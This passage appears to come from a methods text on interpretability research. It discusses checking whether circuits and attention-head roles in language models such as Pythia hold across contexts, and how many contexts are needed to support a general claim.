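If the claim is about a whole circuit, the investigator should also repeat the circuit search within each context and test each resulting circuit in the other contexts. Circuits that have different connections but work well across contexts suggest a single mechanism with interchangeable routes. If circuits transfer between repeated searches in the same context but not between contexts, the mechanism has probably changed.

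A measurement that takes little computation can help decide which heads need the most testing. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculate a head's average contribution for given types of token over a large collection of text. The rest of the head's output is specific to the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace every head's output with its average without harming text prediction, but later they could not. Heads known for learning from the prompt were then among those furthest from their averages. Labelling a head's role from a few prompts is riskiest for such heads, although a large departure from the average doesn't show that the role has changed.

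The number of contexts tested limits how general the claim can be. The formula used for repeated runs, pⁿ = 0.05, applies here if n is the number of contexts and they are drawn at random from the kind the claim covers. If the head passes in all ten contexts, the lower limit on its success rate is 74%. Raising that limit to 95% requires 59 contexts without a failure. Lampinen and colleagues tested steering after two conversations, and Huang and Liu tested the role of the last two MLPs on three prompts. Neither set was a random sample. These tests show that an effect can change with the context, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.
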